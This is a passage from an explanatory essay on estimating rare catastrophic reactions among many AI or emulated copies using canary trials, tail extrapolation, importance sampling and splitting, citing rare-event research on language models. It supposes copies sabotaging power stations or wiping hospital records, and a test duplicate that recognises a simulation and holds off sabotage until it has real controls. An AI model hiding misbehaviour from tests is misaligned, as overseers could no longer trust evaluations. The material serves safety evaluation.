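| 80% | 170 million | About 1,900 |
| Not used, because the assessor starts again with the original 90% belief | 69 million | About 750 |

If the company is 80% confident that City B is no more dangerous than City A, it needs more than twice as many miles in City B as it would if it ignored City A. This is because a company that ignores City A starts by assuming a 90% chance that the car is extremely safe in City B. A company that relies on City A assumes only that City B is probably no more dangerous than City A, which is a much weaker assumption.

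An operator therefore can't justify starting again with 750 canaries just because that number is smaller. The operator needs good reasons to be 90% sure that today's copies are safe, and reasons that concerned fresh copies from the template may no longer apply.

Zhao and colleagues also found that a very long clean record in City A can increase the testing needed in City B. The record makes it more likely that City A is exceptionally safe, and therefore also more likely that City A is safer than City B. If confidence that City B is no worse than City A is 80%, this second possibility eventually dominates the calculation.

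The "no worse" belief is especially hard to defend for copies. In the driver's example, weather records supported the belief and the car stayed the same. Copies change, and Shao and colleagues' agents became less safe with experience. An operator who tested an update on fresh canaries may have no good reason to be even 80% sure that copies with a year of memories are no more vulnerable to it.

### The cost of staying up to date

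The operator can keep drawing fresh canaries from the current population, spread canaries over many ages and jobs, or test a duplicate of each copy before exposing the copy itself. The table shows how many copy-days (one extra copy running for a day) each option requires for a billion copies if a trial lasts one day.

| Method | Cost in copy-days | Main remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 fresh canaries every week for a year | 52,000 | Rare reactions, and changes since the last draw |
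| 29 canaries from each of 1,000 combinations of age and job, once | 29,000 | Unlisted differences, and ages that no copy has reached |
| One duplicate of every copy, once | 1 billion | Duplicates and originals that react differently |
| One duplicate of each of 100,000 copies in dangerous jobs, once | 100,000 | Everyone else |

Fresh canaries are useful when a release takes months, or when copies meet an idea or task at different times. Weekly trials add little running time, because the population runs for about seven million copy-days for every copy-day the trials use. After a year without a reaction, the operator has 52,000 clean canaries and an upper bound of about 58,000 reactions per billion copies. But this bound applies to the average rate over the year. If the rate was zero until last week and then rose to one in 1,000, there was a 37% chance that no canary in the latest batch would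 react.

Smaller, more frequent batches can reveal a sudden change sooner with about the same number of copies. If the rate of catastrophic reactions jumps to one in ten, weekly batches of 1,000 begin to show it after three and a half days on average, while daily batches of 143 take half a day. If the rate jumps to one in 1,000, both take about a week.

For slow reactions, the results are old when they arrive. If psychosis takes eight months to develop, a trial that ends today used copies as they were eight months ago. The operator would also have about 35 weekly batches, or 35,000 canaries, running at any time. If copies become vulnerable in less than eight months, drawing canaries more often won't make the results recent enough.

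Spreading canaries over ages and jobs can reveal a risk that grows with experience. Ten age bands and 100 jobs make 1,000 combinations. With 29 canaries in each, the operator has a 95% chance of detecting a reaction that affects a tenth of the copies in any one combination. But if the oldest copies are two years old, no canary can show what happens at three. The operator could run a few hundred copies at twice the normal speed to keep them ahead of the others in subjective age. These copies would need simulated surroundings, because real customers talk at normal speed.

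Testing a duplicate of every copy is the only one of these methods that accounts for each copy's full history. A one-day trial requires about 2.7 million copy-years of running time, which an operator with spare hardware for 100 million extra copies could finish in ten days. Detecting a reaction that takes eight months to appear would require about 670 million copy-years, and the originals would either have to stop for eight months or continue to diverge from their duplicates.

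Suppose again that the update harms one copy in 10,000. About 100,000 duplicates would react, and the operator would withhold the update from their originals. Some other originals would still react even though their duplicates did not. Their number is about

100,000 × (1 − r),

where r is the correlation between a duplicate and its original. If r is 0.9, about 10,000 originals react. If r is 1, none do, so the correlation that makes an ordinary trial less informative is useful here. Reaching 1 would require deterministic copies and a perfect imitation of each original's surroundings.

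If the duplicates are people, this method may be worse than a gradual release. Releasing the update by doublings would harm between one and two copies on average, instead of 100,000 duplicates. However, testing every duplicate lets the operator give a valuable update to everyone who can tolerate it.

The method makes more sense when a reaction would mainly harm others. If 100,000 copies run power stations, the operator can test a duplicate of each in a simulated control room, where sabotage would not cut off anyone's electricity. This adds only 100,000 copy-days to a wider trial. But the simulation would have to be convincing, because a duplicate that recognised it might hold off sabotage until it had real controls.

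## Estimating reactions too rare for the sample to show

Testing a duplicate of every copy would take a billion runs, but an operator can learn more from a few canaries by estimating how likely each one was to react. Two canaries may both finish a trial healthy even though one had a 5% chance of becoming psychotic and the other had almost none. An operator who saved each canary's state just before the exposure can restore it, repeat the exposure many times and count the reactions. The fraction of runs that end in a reaction estimates that copy's probability of reacting in that situation.

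Suppose an update can harm 1% of copies, and each of those has a 2% chance of reacting on any given run. The overall rate is one reaction in 5,000 runs, so a trial that runs 1,000 canaries once each has only an 18% chance of detecting one. Running each canary 100 times raises that chance above 99.9%, because the sample will include about ten vulnerable canaries and each has an 87% chance of reacting at least once.

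Reruns help only if chance plays a part in whether a given copy reacts. If one copy in 5,000 always reacts and the rest never do, the chance of detection stays at 18% however often each canary runs. Rerunning a deterministic copy also adds nothing, because every run is identical. The operator therefore can't count 100,000 clean runs as 100,000 canaries. The 95% upper bound on the average reaction rate is still 0.3%, because 0.3% of copies could be certain to react and the sample could have missed them all.

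For a language model, the equivalent is the elicitation probability, a term used in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). It is the probability that a fixed query makes the model produce a specified behaviour, such as giving dangerous instructions. A single run can fail to show that this probability is above zero. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested 313 harmful requests on five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it chose words partly at random and answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

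### Extending a line from the ten highest scores

A thousand canaries probably won't include the most vulnerable copy in a billion. But the most vulnerable canaries can show how quickly the highest reaction probability rises as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues use this idea to forecast how a model will respond to far more queries than anyone has tested. Their method works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in a small test set.
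2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Rank the scores. With 1,000 queries, roughly one query in 1,000 reaches the highest score, and one in 100 reaches the tenth highest.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, ln(share of queries above ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
5. Extend the line. The score that one query in n reaches is −(ln n + b)/a, and reversing step 2 turns it back into a probability.

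The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. The highest values drawn from many distributions approach one of three shapes, and one of these, the Gumbel, has a straight tail on this plot. Jones and colleagues give an informal argument for expecting this shape, but the main support for it is that it often fits.

For copies, the operator would use each canary's reaction probability. Suppose the highest among 1,000 canaries is one in 1,000 (10⁻³) and the tenth highest is one in a million (10⁻⁶). A straight line on this scale means the exponent shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of copies. In this example it halves each time, as it does from −6 to −3.

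| Number of copies | Reaction probability of the most vulnerable copy |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 18% |
| 1 million | 42% |
| 1 billion | 90% |

This line gives an average reaction rate of about one in 67,000 across all copies, or 15,000 reactions among a billion copies. If the operator had run each of the 1,000 canaries only once, almost certainly none would have reacted, and the rule of three would have given an upper limit of three million reactions.

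The forecast is much more precise than that bound, but it depends heavily on a few canaries. If the most vulnerable canary had a one in 300 chance of reacting instead of one in 1,000, a line through the same two ranks would predict about 40,000 reactions.

### How well the forecasts worked

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. Another model wrote 100,000 requests for each subject. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual figure 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, and 72% of the time across all the sizes they tried.

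The average error across all sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

They also forecast the chance that at least one query in a large set produces the behaviour when each query runs once. The calculation uses the detection formula with a separate probability for each query, so the result can be high even when every individual probability is low.

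In most of these tests, the researchers could calculate the exact probability of one chosen harmful sentence without rerunning anything, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The operator would have to estimate probabilities from reruns, and the tenth canary in the example would need several million reruns to show a probability of one in a million. With 1,000 reruns each, nearly all the canaries would have an estimate of zero, leaving too few points to fit a line.

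In a smaller experiment, closer to what an operator could do, Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku answer each of 10,000 requests at least 100 times, or 500 times if fewer than ten requests had produced the behaviour. In some comparisons, no request in the small sample produced the behaviour more than half the time, but at least one in the larger set did. The forecast predicted this in 75% of those comparisons.

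The forecasts reached at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, while going from 1,000 canaries to a billion copies requires extrapolating across six. Jones and colleagues expect the linear trend to continue that far, but generating enough queries to check would be too expensive.

### When the line is wrong

According to *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), an accurate forecast requires that the tail stay straight all the way to the size of the full population and that the test set include the kinds of input that will produce the highest scores.

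The second condition fails if a rare group is much more vulnerable than everyone else. For example, the canaries might include none of the copies that sit with dying patients. The ten highest scores would then come from other jobs, and the line through them might predict 15,000 reactions when the update would harm a million copies in that one job. Rerunning the same canaries would estimate the line more precisely but wouldn't correct this error.

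Natural data can cause the same problem. Schwarzer and Niekum took real user messages marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. They chose one sample to illustrate a large error. In that sample, the forecast made from 250 messages for 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60.

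They also show that when the tail is straight, fitting ten points tends to make the forecast slightly too high, which may be why Jones and colleagues had more overestimates than underestimates. A rare group or a bend in the tail can easily outweigh this bias, so it is not a dependable safety margin.

The proposed solution is to retrain the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where users try to extract a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But without a safeguard, retraining raised the highest chance of leaking the password from about 11% to over 50%, so the model became easier to forecast but more dangerous. If an operator retrained a template this way, the earlier trials would also no longer apply to its new copies.

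### Importance sampling

If a reaction is too rare to appear in any affordable number of reruns, the operator can make an altered version of the copy that reacts more often. Each reaction then gets a weight that corrects for how much more likely the alteration made it. This is called importance sampling, and the estimated reaction probability is

(1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x).

Here k is the number of runs of the altered version, and x is everything the copy does in one run. h(x) is 1 if the run contains a reaction and 0 if it doesn't. p(x) is the probability that the original copy would do exactly x, and q(x) is the probability that the altered version would.

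As a simplified example, suppose an AI agent can wipe a hospital's records in two ways, each with a probability of five in 100,000, so the true reaction rate is one in 10,000. The operator runs an altered version of the agent 500 times.

| What the agent does | Original | Altered version | Weight, p/q | Expected cases in 500 runs | Cases × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the database | 0.005% | 20% | 0.00025 | 100 | 0.025 |
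| Overwrites it with an empty file | 0.005% | 1% | 0.005 | 5 | 0.025 |

The last column adds up to 0.05, and dividing that by 500 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. 500 runs of the original would have shown no reaction about 95% of the time.

The altered version has to produce every kind of reaction reasonably often. If it overwrote the database in only one run in 10,000, each case would have a weight of 0.5. About 95% of trials would then contain no overwriting and give roughly half the true rate, with no sign that anything was missing. Most of the remaining trials would give about ten times the true rate. The estimates would still be right on average, but if the altered version never overwrote the database, even the average would be too low.

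Angell and colleagues made their altered versions by shifting a model's internal activity towards misbehaviour, while keeping its behaviour as close to the original's as possible. On tests of harmful answers, flattery and invented facts, the method matched the results of ordinary repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate rates near one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

They used the same technique to measure how much a query's wording matters. They had another model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the target, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it went from about five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A canary's probability of reacting could depend just as much on its situation. A copy that almost never reacts to a political argument in a newspaper might often react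 when a friend makes the same argument.

Angell and colleagues then used a random 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest risks among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was a fairly easy test, because nearly every original request had rewordings in both groups. The copies that matter most may not resemble any of an operator's canaries that closely.

### Rarer events and more faithful versions

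Angell and colleagues needed examples of the misbehaviour to build their altered versions, but there may be no example of a one-in-a-billion reaction. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (September 2026), Yang, Mittal and colleagues instead train the altered version towards something that makes the event more likely. If the event is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data, for example, they suggest rewarding the delete command alone.

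The researchers tested the method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular word in a short text, because they could calculate those probabilities accurately by other means. For words with a probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, in texts of 50 tokens (words or parts of words), the method needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time, compared with 92 million for ordinary sampling. Ordinary sampling took about 950 times as much compute as the method, including the compute used to train the altered version.

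With only 128 samples after training, estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were usually within a factor of about 15. An operator whose estimate was ten reactions among a billion copies could expect anything from none to about 150. That range is still far more informative than an upper bound of three million.

The advantage shrank for more complicated events. When a text had to contain three given words in any order, the method was at best 11 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, and it was less efficient for the more common combinations. The models were also small, with at most 2.6 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues warn that stable weights do not prove that the altered version covers every way the event can happen. The same problem arises with the agent that rarely overwrites the database.

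*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, November 2026) measured how closely altered versions reproduce genuine rare behaviour. The researchers generated a billion replies from a small model, 50 million to each of 20 prompts. They then had hundreds of real examples of behaviours as rare as one reply in 100,000 to compare with the altered versions' replies.

No method both matched the original model's behaviour closely and needed little computation. When the original model swore while explaining a slang phrase, it usually still gave a sensible definition, but one altered version produced strings of nonsense with a swear word in the middle. Training on real examples gave the most faithful results, but finding those examples required the large search that altered versions are supposed to avoid. Every method did worse on two more complicated behaviours that only another AI model could recognise,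 even though these occurred in about two and nine replies per 10,000.

More faithful versions also gave more accurate probability estimates. Faithfulness matters to operators for another reason too, because an altered copy might sabotage a power station in a crude way that no ordinary copy would choose, and engineers who studied it could guard against the wrong thing.

### Minds without known probabilities

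Importance sampling needs the ratio p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability that the original version would behave in exactly the way x, and q(x) is the probability that the altered version would. For a language model, the operator can calculate both by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words. This may not be possible for a brain emulation, because its behaviour could depend on random hardware faults whose exact probabilities nobody would know. If all its randomness came from a software random-number generator, the operator would know the probability of every draw. But even a short experience could involve billions of draws, and the ratios would probably vary too much to be useful.

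Extrapolation is less demanding, since its scores can come from reruns and don't have to be probabilities. Schwarzer and Niekum also applied the method to an agent crossing a grid with traps, and scored how far the agent fell short of the best possible result. An operator could perhaps score each canary by its worst moment of distress, as long as higher distress reliably meant a breakdown was closer.

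A graded score also allows a method called splitting, which treats a rare event as the last in a chain of more likely steps. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use it with nothing but a model's inputs and outputs. Applied to canaries, it might work like this. The operator runs 1,000 canaries and keeps the 100 most distressed. The operator then makes small random changes to the situations of those 100 until there are 900 new cases at least as distressing, and keeps the worst tenth of the combined 1,000. Each round reaches a level of distress that is about ten times rarer. If 20% of the cases react after three rounds, the estimated reaction rate is

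0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 in 5,000.

This takes at least 3,700 runs. Ordinary canaries would need about 15,000 for a 95% chance of showing even one reaction at that rate.

Eshra and colleagues used the method to estimate how often a prompt makes a model ramble or repeat itself at great length. From 3,700 runs, they estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort would produce at least 20,000 tokens for about three prompts in 10,000. The method agreed with ordinary sampling in the four cases where they compared the two.

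The prompts were artificial strings of tokens, and changing how the researchers generated them could change an estimate a hundredfold. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe the figures as a way to compare models, not as rates in real use. An operator who invented situations would have the same problem. The small changes would have to keep each kind of situation as common as it is in the population, or the result wouldn't apply to that population.

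Splitting also depends on warning signs. Rising distress may help the operator find copies heading toward psychosis, but a copy that secretly decides on sabotage may seem calm until it acts. Every copy would then get the same score, and the operator couldn't tell which ones to follow.

If the copies are people, both splitting and importance sampling raise serious moral problems. Splitting concentrates runs in the most distressing situations, where more than two-thirds of the runs in the example would take place. Importance sampling requires a version of a person designed to break down. Even when the copies aren't people, Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately causing many severe failures during a test can be dangerous, which is one reason they prefer extrapolation.

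### Reactions that nobody has defined

OpenAI's replays of real conversations could not show failures much rarer than one in 200,000 messages. These methods can estimate some rarer failures, but they all need someone to decide beforehand what counts as a failure. Even a slightly narrow definition can leave out most of the danger. In their main tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one exact harmful sentence, and they note that this misses the same instructions in a different word order.

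A reaction nobody has thought of would be missing from the scores. If the operator looks only for psychosis and sabotage, a canary that stops caring about its children would count as healthy in every rerun. The extrapolated line would not include such cases, and a version altered to show more psychosis might show no more of them than the original.
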